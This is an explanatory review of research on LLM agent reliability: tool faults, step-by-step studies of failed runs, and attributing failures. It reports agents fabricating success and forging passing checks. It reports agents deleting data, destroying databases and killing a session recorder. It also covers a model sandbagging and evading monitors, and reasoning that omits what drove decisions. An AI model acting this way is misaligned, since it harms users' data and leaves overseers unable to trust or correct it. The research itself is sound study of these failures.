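Gupta's agents encountered faults in roughly 15% to 20% of calls, including timeouts, rate limits and partial responses. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting lost 7.5% of its reliability, while a more elaborate one that also wrote reflections on its failures lost 10%. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

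The losses were much larger when faults persisted. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools. Of these faults, 91% were permanent, so the same call would fail every time until somebody repaired the tool. Agents met about four faults per run, and their average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

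Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, because a permanent fault can make a task impossible. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark that changes a programmer's workspace during a task, includes only cases where an agent can still recover. It is more worrying that the damaged runs looked so normal. More than 90% of the runs with faults ended without a crash or timeout, so an operator who counted only crashes would have missed most of the damage.

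### Loud and silent faults

A *loud* fault returns an error message, while a *silent* fault returns a result in the expected format with the wrong content. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for online shopping agents, traces the concept of silent faults to earlier work on faulty tools. Kraishan's experiment is the most direct comparison of the two kinds. Six models attempted 24 tasks in areas including file systems, travel bookings and share trading. The silent fault changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. A judge model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote next and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

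| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as an undisturbed run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The 58.8% figure overstates how often agents recognised wrong values, because the agents also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. If such false reports are equally likely with and without a fault, the agents recognised about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the loud faults.

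Only the missing tool clearly lowered the chance of reaching the usual end state. This measure can miss harm from the wrong values, because Kraishan's injector altered only what the agent read, not the underlying data. An agent could leave every booking in order and still tell the customer the wrong price. Together with the results of Iannillo and colleagues, this suggests that a fault's persistence mainly affects whether an agent can finish its task, while its visibility mainly affects whether anyone notices the error.

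Silent faults are also more likely to cascade. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long plans with many tools, agents passed the wrong value on to another tool in 42.2% of follow-ups to a silent fault. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. After a loud fault, the share was zero, as expected, because an error message contains no value to pass on, but agents sometimes kept looking for tools that depended on the failed call instead of choosing another route.

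### Remedies and their costs

Retrying takes few extra steps and works well for temporary faults that produce a visible error. In *AgentCheck*, automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout-related faults from as little as 30% to 100%. The same agent passed only 3 or 4 of 10 tests with stale data whatever the remedy, since a second request returns the same stale record. Retrying can also do harm, such as paying twice when the first payment went through but its confirmation timed out. Kraishan's figure of 0.53 extra steps per timeout does not include this risk, because none of the faults in that study left a system half-changed.

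Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. When Kraishan instructed two models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, they did not detect significantly more faults. A short warning helped in a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, but those models only had to accept or reject a single result. Checking may be harder in the middle of a longer plan.

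Training on failures looks more promising for faults that produce an error. According to Kraishan, PALADIN, a 2025 system trained on runs with injected execution errors, recovered from 89.86% of failures, compared with 23.75% for agents without this training. The method requires a supply of realistic failures and access to the model's training, which most customers of commercial models don't have. It is also unclear whether it would help with faults that produce no error.

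Another option is to have the agent ask for help or refuse to act when it is unsure, though this takes a person's time and leaves some work unfinished. It also depends on the agent's confidence being a useful predictor of success. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and hands over the 20 it is least confident about. If its confidence is unrelated to success, as it was for most models on τ-bench, it will on average hand over 16 tasks it would have done correctly and keep 16 of its 20 failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models to make better predictions in text games. In one game, they became better at telling failing attempts from successful ones in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. Such training would be of little use for deciding when to interrupt a long task.

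### Older and newer models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Their confidence became more accurate on average, and the latest models generally coped somewhat better with rewording. Fault tolerance had little room to improve because most models already scored near the maximum on these mild tests.

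Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably helps models cope with tool failures. Iannillo and colleagues compared two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and the larger one did not keep a greater share of its normal score when tools failed, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models changed their next action after a fault more often than ordinary models from the same families, but they treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and recovered no more often.

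Huang and colleagues tested recent models under changed conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 66.2 over all tasks but 30.3 on the first task after a change, a gap of 36 points. GPT-6.1 Sol did better on both measures, but its gap was still 35 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly lower than GPT-6.1 Sol overall but higher on the first task after a change, at 44.8. A small gap can also reflect poor overall performance. GPT-5.4's gap was under 3 points because it scored only 15.0 over all tasks.

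## Step-by-step studies of failed runs

Somebody has to read an agent's run to find the mistakes it made on its own, whereas experimenters who plant an error or break a tool already know where the trouble started. Three studies from 2026 read runs step by step and measured when errors entered, how long they lasted and whether agents noticed them.

### The runs and their annotators

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs that combined seven models with three harnesses on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels.

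*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench (software repair) and 102 on BixBench (analyses of biological data). Two people looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved disagreements. Language models then sorted the mistakes into types and judged whether the agent had noticed them.

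Wang and colleagues, who described the "Alex Turner" run, also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of these runs, the agents were answering research questions. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation.

| Study | Runs | Final labels by | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,794, of which 1,184 failed | People, from a model's draft | 0.78 to 0.94 |
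| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518, of which about 1,370 failed | People for mistakes, models for their types | 0.77 on whether there was a mistake, 0.73 on which step |
| Wang and colleagues | 95, all failed | A language model | Not measured |

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest values may overstate agreement, because both annotators started from the same draft. Wang and colleagues instead compared their results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. Their results were within one step of those labels in 59% of cases.

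The Terminal-Bench results are not independent. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from a public collection that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) released with *CodeTracer*, a tool for tracing agents' errors. Rahman and colleagues drew on the same collection and checked their step labels against it. Neither team reports how many runs the two samples share. Their agreement about terminal work therefore mainly shows that two groups of annotators read similar runs in similar ways. Wang and colleagues' 95 runs come from elsewhere.

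The terminal and software runs come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the systems that Zhao and colleagues studied passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. Newer agents fail less often, and perhaps differently. Stuck agents are also underrepresented, because Li and colleagues removed 1,425 runs that had timed out and Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally.

### A failed `cd` command

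In one Terminal-Bench run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository and commit it. At step 2, it searched for the repository and tried to enter it with `cd`, the command that changes the current directory. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, in the folder /app. A successful `cd` also prints nothing, and the agent assumed it was now inside the repository. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site into /app. At step 23, it tried to add the files to the repository and received the error "not a git repository".

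Zhao and colleagues mark three points in a failed run. The decisive error here is the unchecked `cd` at step 2. *Lock-in*, the point after which they observed no correct recovery, is step 6. The first visible sign of the problem in the output is the error message at step 23. Git normally prints the same error when branch commands are run outside a repository, but the published excerpt shows no output from the branch commands at step 6. If Git printed the error then, the agent missed a much earlier warning.

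Across the failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first visible sign. The median run lasted 27 steps.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, even though the median steps at which they occurred were five apart. These figures can differ because the gaps varied widely. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the decisive error itself, while in 20% the agent could still recover for more than ten steps afterward.

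Lock-in depends on what the agent went on to do, so it doesn't show that rescue was impossible. Someone checking the website run at step 10 could have told the agent to move its files, with little work lost. The one-step median therefore reflects how rarely these agents corrected themselves more than how quickly a supervisor would have had to act.

Failures start later in some kinds of task than in others. Rahman and colleagues found that the first mistake in failed terminal runs came at a median of step 7, and the runs had a median length of 24 steps. In failed software repair runs, it came at a median of step 14, and the median length was 23.

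### False premises

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mostly to obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. Agents also ignored or forgot a stated requirement in 14.9% of cases.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and learned that `sudo` was not installed. It then entered two commands joined by `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds. The first created the directory, and the second failed because it used `sudo` again. The second command's error showed that the first had worked, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and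 built everything in another location.

Misuse of available information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. But the boundary between the categories is a matter of judgement. For example, an agent that misunderstands `&&` could equally be said to lack knowledge.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in failures on research questions. They attribute 42% of failures to a wrong decision made with adequate information, 26% to an invented fact or result, and 11% to an observation that an agent misread or dropped. In one of their two main systems, a manager recruited specialists for each question, and 39% of failures began with an invented fact or result. Another 20% began before the specialists started work, mostly because the manager gave them a garbled or altered version of the question. In the other system, an orchestrator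 directed a fixed team, and only 7% of failures began with an invented fact or result.

### Where a run first went wrong

Each study marks one step as the place where a run went wrong, but their rules differ.

| Study | Name of the step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake | The earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence then available and led away from a solution |
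| Zhao and colleagues | Decisive error | The error that determined the failure, chosen in hindsight |
| Wang and colleagues | Origin | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure |
| Li and colleagues | Error-critical step | The earliest wrong decision found by tracing back from the failed test |

Suppose an agent edits the wrong file at step 3 and restores it at step 5. At step 9, it wrongly assumes a software library is installed. At step 14, it ignores a warning that the library is missing, and the task fails. The first mistake is at step 3, although the agent repaired it. The origin of the failure is at step 9. The decisive error could be at step 9 or step 14, depending on whether the annotator thinks heeding the warning would have prevented the failure.

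Wang and colleagues compared the origin of each failure with the decisive step marked in human labels. The two were the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, while the origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it. In most of the later cases, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different one caused the failure.

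*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop applications, also distinguishes an error from its first sign. Its ten annotators marked the root cause of each failure and, separately, the step at which the failure became visible.

Rahman and colleagues tried to keep hindsight out of their labels by judging each decision on what the agent knew at the time. But hindsight may have influenced even these labels, because the team checked them against a collection whose annotators had started from the failed test and worked backwards.

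Rerunning the agent gives a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, repeatedly restarted an agent from points inside 47 of its own failed runs on software repairs. They estimated

*V*(*h*ₜ) = the probability of success if the agent continues from history *h*ₜ with its remaining steps

The decisive step is then the one with the largest drop in *V*. In some of these runs, a person labelled the first mistake using the rule of Rahman and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested 10 labelled steps, and *V* did not drop at 5 of them. This is a small sample, and the labels were not necessarily wrong. If an agent nearly always makes the same mistake at a certain point, its chance of success is already low before that point, so *V* has little room to drop. *V* also stays the same if the agent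 usually repairs the mistake later.

Some failures have no single turning point. In 588 failed runs, 43% of the total, Rahman and colleagues found no step that they could label as wrong, and they suggest that these failures built up gradually. The restarts partly support this. About two thirds of the labels in that experiment were on runs where no single drop in *V* accounted for half the loss. But some tasks may have been beyond the agent, so that it had no chance of success to lose. In the initial tests by Shen and colleagues, the agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 tasks.

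### How long errors persist

Because Rahman and colleagues had a label for every step of the terminal and software runs, they could measure how often one wrong step followed another. These are the two probabilities in the two-state formula, *w* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *c*). (Their paper refers to the terminal tasks as "computer use".)

| | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (*a*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
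| Next step wrong after a wrong step (*c*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of wrong steps from the formula (*w*) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The formula comes close to the measured shares, but this is not evidence for the two-state model. Every wrong step follows either a correct step or a wrong one, so the three quantities must have almost exactly this relationship in any long sequence.

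The model overestimates how often agents recover. With these values, a streak of wrong steps lasts an average of 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in terminal work. If the end of a streak meant that the agent was back in a correct state, 95% of software runs and 89% of terminal runs would end in a correct state. But agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with at least one mistake.

The explanation is that the labels record whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not whether the resulting state was correct. An agent can therefore take many correct steps based on one false belief. In the website run, the agent spent 16 steps writing pages, and all the files went to the wrong place, but each step could pass as correct given what the agent believed. The measured *c* therefore understates how long the damage lasts.

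The jump from 5.3% to 58.1% could also overstate how much one error causes the next, because some runs were worse than others. All the wrong steps in terminal work were in 829 of the 1,851 runs. If those runs were of average length, about 24% of their steps were wrong. Even if errors were scattered randomly within those runs, another wrong step would follow a wrong one about 24% of the time. The same calculation gives about 9% for software repair. The measured values are far higher, so errors did cluster within runs. As with Song and Cai's results, though, clustering does not prove that one error caused another.

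The judge models also classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. In failed runs, new mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Mistakes in carrying out an action, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while mistakes in reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes. An engineer who sees a series of rejected commands in a log may therefore need to look further back for the cause. Two judge models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (κ = 0.64).

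### Noticing and recovering

Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" with three parts. After the first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%, and kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%. All three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs.

After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software repair tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. In software repair, they overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, while in terminal work they usually noticed that something was wrong. Within each domain, the recovery rate was almost the same whether or not the agent had noticed its mistake.

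Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the available feedback. A failing software test can expose a mistake the agent overlooked, and a passing test can confirm the repair. Many terminal tasks provide no such feedback. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the feedback within the same task, and runs on terminal tasks may have been harder to rescue for other reasons. Agents did poorly on both counts in the biological analyses, though there were few of these runs.

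Mistakes were also common in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, while Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in 30% of them, and in 23% of those on Terminal-Bench. The samples overlap, so most of the gap probably comes from how each study defined a mistake, and a recovery rate is hard to interpret without that definition. For example, an agent that mistypes a command and immediately corrects it has made an error but has hardly left the path to a solution.

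Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on a warning matters more to success than seeing one. However, the comparison is biased against the failed runs, because only responses before lock-in counted and the median first sign came after the median lock-in. Many agents in the failed runs may have had no warning early enough to respond to.

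### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error occurred.

Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, so the evidence went unused in 60 runs, or 88%. In one of these, an agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms remarked that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

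An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and the agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, but four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem came back in a different form.

The finding that no response fully worked is largely a result of how the researchers selected the runs. They included only failed runs and defined the origin as a fault whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that an agent had completely removed could not be the origin. The cases show how attempted repairs fail, but not how often. Without a group of successful runs, they also can't show how often agents make good use of contradictory evidence.

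The relevant evidence is also easier to recognise once the outcome is known. A long run may include many warnings that turn out not to matter, and Wang and colleagues did not count those. Their result is still consistent with the experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning but still gave the false answer.

### Silent failures

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if the last step of the run is labeled "correct". By this definition, 84.1% of failed terminal and software runs were silent, though a figure caption in the paper gives 83.5%. The rate was 87.6% in terminal work and 70.7% in software repair.

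These figures include failed runs in which annotators labelled no step as wrong, which count as silent by definition. Without those runs, the rate is about 70% overall, 78% in terminal work and 41% in software repair. So in most terminal runs with an identifiable mistake, the agent still finished on a step that looked sound. This was less common in software repair, where tests could expose the problem.

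A failed run that ends silently may still have shown warnings earlier. Zhao and colleagues found a visible sign of error at some point in 72% of failed runs. For example, an agent may receive an error message at step 16, misread it, and write a tidy final summary at step 27.

### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues ended soon after lock-in. In the rest, the agents kept working. The researchers classified each run by the activity that took up most of its remaining steps:

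| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agents used the most steps repairing the wrong problem. They had realised that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and each repair could look sensible by itself.

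Fabrication occurred at some point in 26% of failed runs and was the main activity in 15%. Wang and colleagues also report a figure of 26%, but theirs is the share of failures that started with an invented fact or result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause, because 84% of it began at or after lock-in. But the median start was the lock-in step itself. An agent that decides to fake a result usually stops looking for a real one, so in some runs the fabrication may have ended the chance of recovery.

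Terminal-Bench's tests caught these fabrications, so the runs count as failures, but outside a benchmark there may be no test to expose them. Rahman and colleagues saw agents write placeholder solutions, simulate a finished run or forge a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks without an automatic test. Li and colleagues report similar behaviour on tasks that none of their five models could solve, where agents often presented placeholder output as real or stopped early.

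### Unsafe actions in solved tasks

A run can also pass its test after doing harm. In one case that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent still passed because the test checked only whether it had built the project. Another agent passed after killing the process that was recording its session.

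Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to identify 65 unsafe actions in the 2,518 runs. These included 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. According to the judge, none of the actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Many of the actions happened late in long runs, when agents were clearing files or freeing resources to continue.

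Depending on the judge model, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action. The rate in deployment could be quite different, since it depends on what an agent has permission to change and what else is stored on the machine.

Annotators marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because an action such as deleting a directory can free disk space and finish the task. An error rate based on progress towards the goal therefore leaves out damage to anything the goal doesn't mention.

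### More mistakes or costlier ones

Greater autonomy could make failures more common in two ways. An agent might make new mistakes at a higher rate the longer it works without a check, or it might make them at the same rate but have more time to build on each one before anyone intervenes. Rahman and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that the reason agents fail on long tasks is not that they make more mistakes than on short ones.

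In their data, mistakes were concentrated in fewer runs than they would be if every step were equally risky, as the simplest theory assumes. With a 5.3% chance of starting an error at each step of terminal work, an average run of 31 steps would be free of mistakes about 18% of the time, but 55% of the runs had no step labelled wrong. Differences in run length explain part of the gap, but some runs must also have been much riskier than others, probably because the tasks were harder.

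Task difficulty can also make long runs look riskier than they are. Zhao and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding runs, in which longer runs failed more often overall but less often after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Agents need time to gather information and test their work, so cutting a run short can also cause failure.

Extra steps do little to help an agent that has already gone wrong. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on a run's length from 10 steps to 40, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but raising it from 40 to 100 added less than 4 percentage points. GPT-5 gained nothing beyond 40 steps. Because the tasks stay the same under each limit, task difficulty affects this result less than it would affect a comparison between long and short runs.

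The studies provide better evidence that uncorrected mistakes do harm than that agents make new ones at a rising rate. Mistakes clustered, most agents continued after lock-in, and new mistakes made up a smaller share of the total late in failed runs. But the total also rose towards the end of those runs, so the smaller share does not prove that new mistakes became less frequent. None of the researchers varied how often a person checked the agent's work. To separate the two explanations, they would have to give the same agent the same tasks with checks at different intervals, then count both the new mistakes and the steps that relied on them.

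## Tests of whether an agent's decisions can be explained

Annotators of failed runs could often mark the step where an agent went wrong, but they could seldom tell from the log why the model had taken it. The right fix depends on that reason. An agent that deleted the wrong directory because it misread a path may need a clearer tool, while one that ignored an instruction to leave the directory alone may need narrower permissions.

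An investigator has up to four records: the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, its explanation afterwards, the activity inside the model, and the log of its actions. An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the factors that produced the decision. Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that could affect the decision and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. Close reading can't establish faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation may be plausible.

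### Stated reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version of the usual experiment. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question with a new opening sentence, in which a Stanford professor favours an option the model did not pick. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. A model that switches from B to C and writes a paragraph on the merits of C, without mentioning the professor, has probably left out a cause of its answer. But models also change their answers by chance, and with four options, a random change would land on the hinted one a third of the time.

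In 2025, Anthropic ran hint tests on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning often left out what had driven the answer, with faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

Such percentages depend heavily on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), several families of reasoning models had an overall faithfulness score of 69.7% with a Claude Sonnet judge and 82.6% with a second automatic classifier. The two scores differed by 43 percentage points for hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion. The paper also reports that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule, but this finding is less reliable if the classifiers disagree most about social pressure.

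Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it need not. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and it finds a good one and answers C because of it. The stated argument produced the answer, although the text omits why the model looked for it. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and judge reasoning faithful because it mentions a hint that had no influence.

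Leaving an influence out of the stated reasoning can mislead anyone tracing a cascade. If a false memory entry steered an agent towards a bad plan, and its reasoning defends the plan without mentioning the entry, an investigator who relies on that reasoning will look for the cause in the wrong place. Most hint tests use exam-style questions, so their percentages can't be taken as rates for agents at work.

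### Monitorability

Stated reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. It is *monitorable* to the extent that a reader can use it to learn something important about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is breaking a rule. Gizmodo mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described reading this reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

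OpenAI's newest published findings, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, support the view that agents' decisions are opaque. The overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its stated reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

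These results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags are reassuring only if the monitors still catch what they used to, which is less certain when monitorability declines. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that examine more than a model's stated reasoning.

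OpenAI's adversarial tests are less directly relevant to ordinary mistakes. An agent that has misread a file name has not been instructed to conceal the error. To explain such a mistake, an investigator mainly needs the agent's reasoning to mention the assumption behind the action. The tests did not measure whether reasoning includes such assumptions.

### Explanations given afterwards

Many users never see a model's reasoning and read only its final answer or report. The hint experiment can test this record as well, by comparing how often the reasoning and the answer acknowledge the same hint. *Lie to Me* found three models with an almost complete split:

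| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The figures come from keyword matching, so they show only the direction and rough size of the gap. They also don't prove that the models concealed anything, because nobody had asked the models what influenced them and a short answer leaves out many things.

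A model asked to explain its decisions after a run has little more evidence than the investigator questioning it. It reads the saved text of the run and writes a likely account of it. If the harness has discarded the earlier reasoning, the model has to infer its motives from its actions. The explanation will also probably repeat any false belief recorded in the log. In the office-service experiment by Xu, Yin and colleagues, nearly all the agents that failed had reported success.

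### Activity inside the model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers, or *activations*. If a probe can predict a model's answer long before the stated reasoning reaches a conclusion, the later reasoning probably did not determine the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 work that found this pattern and called it "reasoning theater".

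Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, had models read the logs of other agents' failures. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each step and trained a probe to recognise the step that human experts had blamed. They then compared the probe's choice with the step the model named when asked. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. On longer logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%, or 2 and 8 of 28 test runs.

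Unlike the prompted model, the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. Some of its success may come from learning where in a log the blamed step tends to be. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. Qwen 7B then named the right step in 30.2% of short logs, which suggests that it had usable information that was not reaching its answers. All seven models in these experiments were small, and the best prompted commercial models did better than any of the probes.

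Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, averaged the agent's own activations over successful customer-service runs and measured how far each step of a new run departed from that average. The largest departure separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a similar measure of the run's text. For failures without a tool error, the activation measure's AUROC fell to 0.624. The score can show that a step was unusual, but not what was unusual about it. Naagarajan and Streif searched for individual internal features that marked failing steps and found almost none.

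### Action logs and replay

A log records the order of events. To find out whether one event caused a failure, researchers have to rerun the task or at least reconstruct its state. Naagarajan and Streif reconstructed the state of airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Giving away the last seat on a customer's flight could be such a change.

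The goal became unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) by an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer to a human. The share of failures in which the goal became unreachable depended strongly on the task and the agent. It was 2.3% in retail tasks, 36.4% in airline tasks, and 87.4% when GPT-4.1 handled telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark.

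*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for runs that have no database to check. The method repeats one step many times with the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, much as Shen and colleagues did with their restarts. This gives an effect size for the step rather than a verdict on it.

If an agent gives up on a task it could still have completed, there may be no definite answer to which step caused the failure. Most attribution tests assume there is one.

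### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on research questions. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs, some of which exceed 100 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents, such as one that browses the web.

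Three experts named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. The work took 84 hours, nearly half an hour per run, partly because the experts had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the information had never been there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed.

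Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same. Averaged over their test conditions, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. No single method achieved both. When it read the whole log, it picked the right step in the short runs less often than random guessing would. It was better at finding patterns over many runs, and every method correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often.

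In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 6.9%. The scores differ because a team has only a few agents but each agent acts many times, so a judge can blame the right agent for the wrong action.

### Results since 2025

Newer models and methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model together with its harness. Zheng and colleagues simply prompted several commercial models, including Claude Opus 5. The table also includes a rule that always picks the last step in Magentic-One runs and the first step in the others, regardless of what the runs contain.

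| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Fixed position | – | 12% | – | 16% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| *FALAT* | 73% | 29% | 68% | 46% |
| Trained 9B model (Su and colleagues) | 68% | 29% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
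| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

The GPT-4o row is for the condition in which the judge did not know the correct answer to the research question. The last two rows cover only 28 and 63 test runs, which is too few to draw any conclusion from the difference between the two Claude models.

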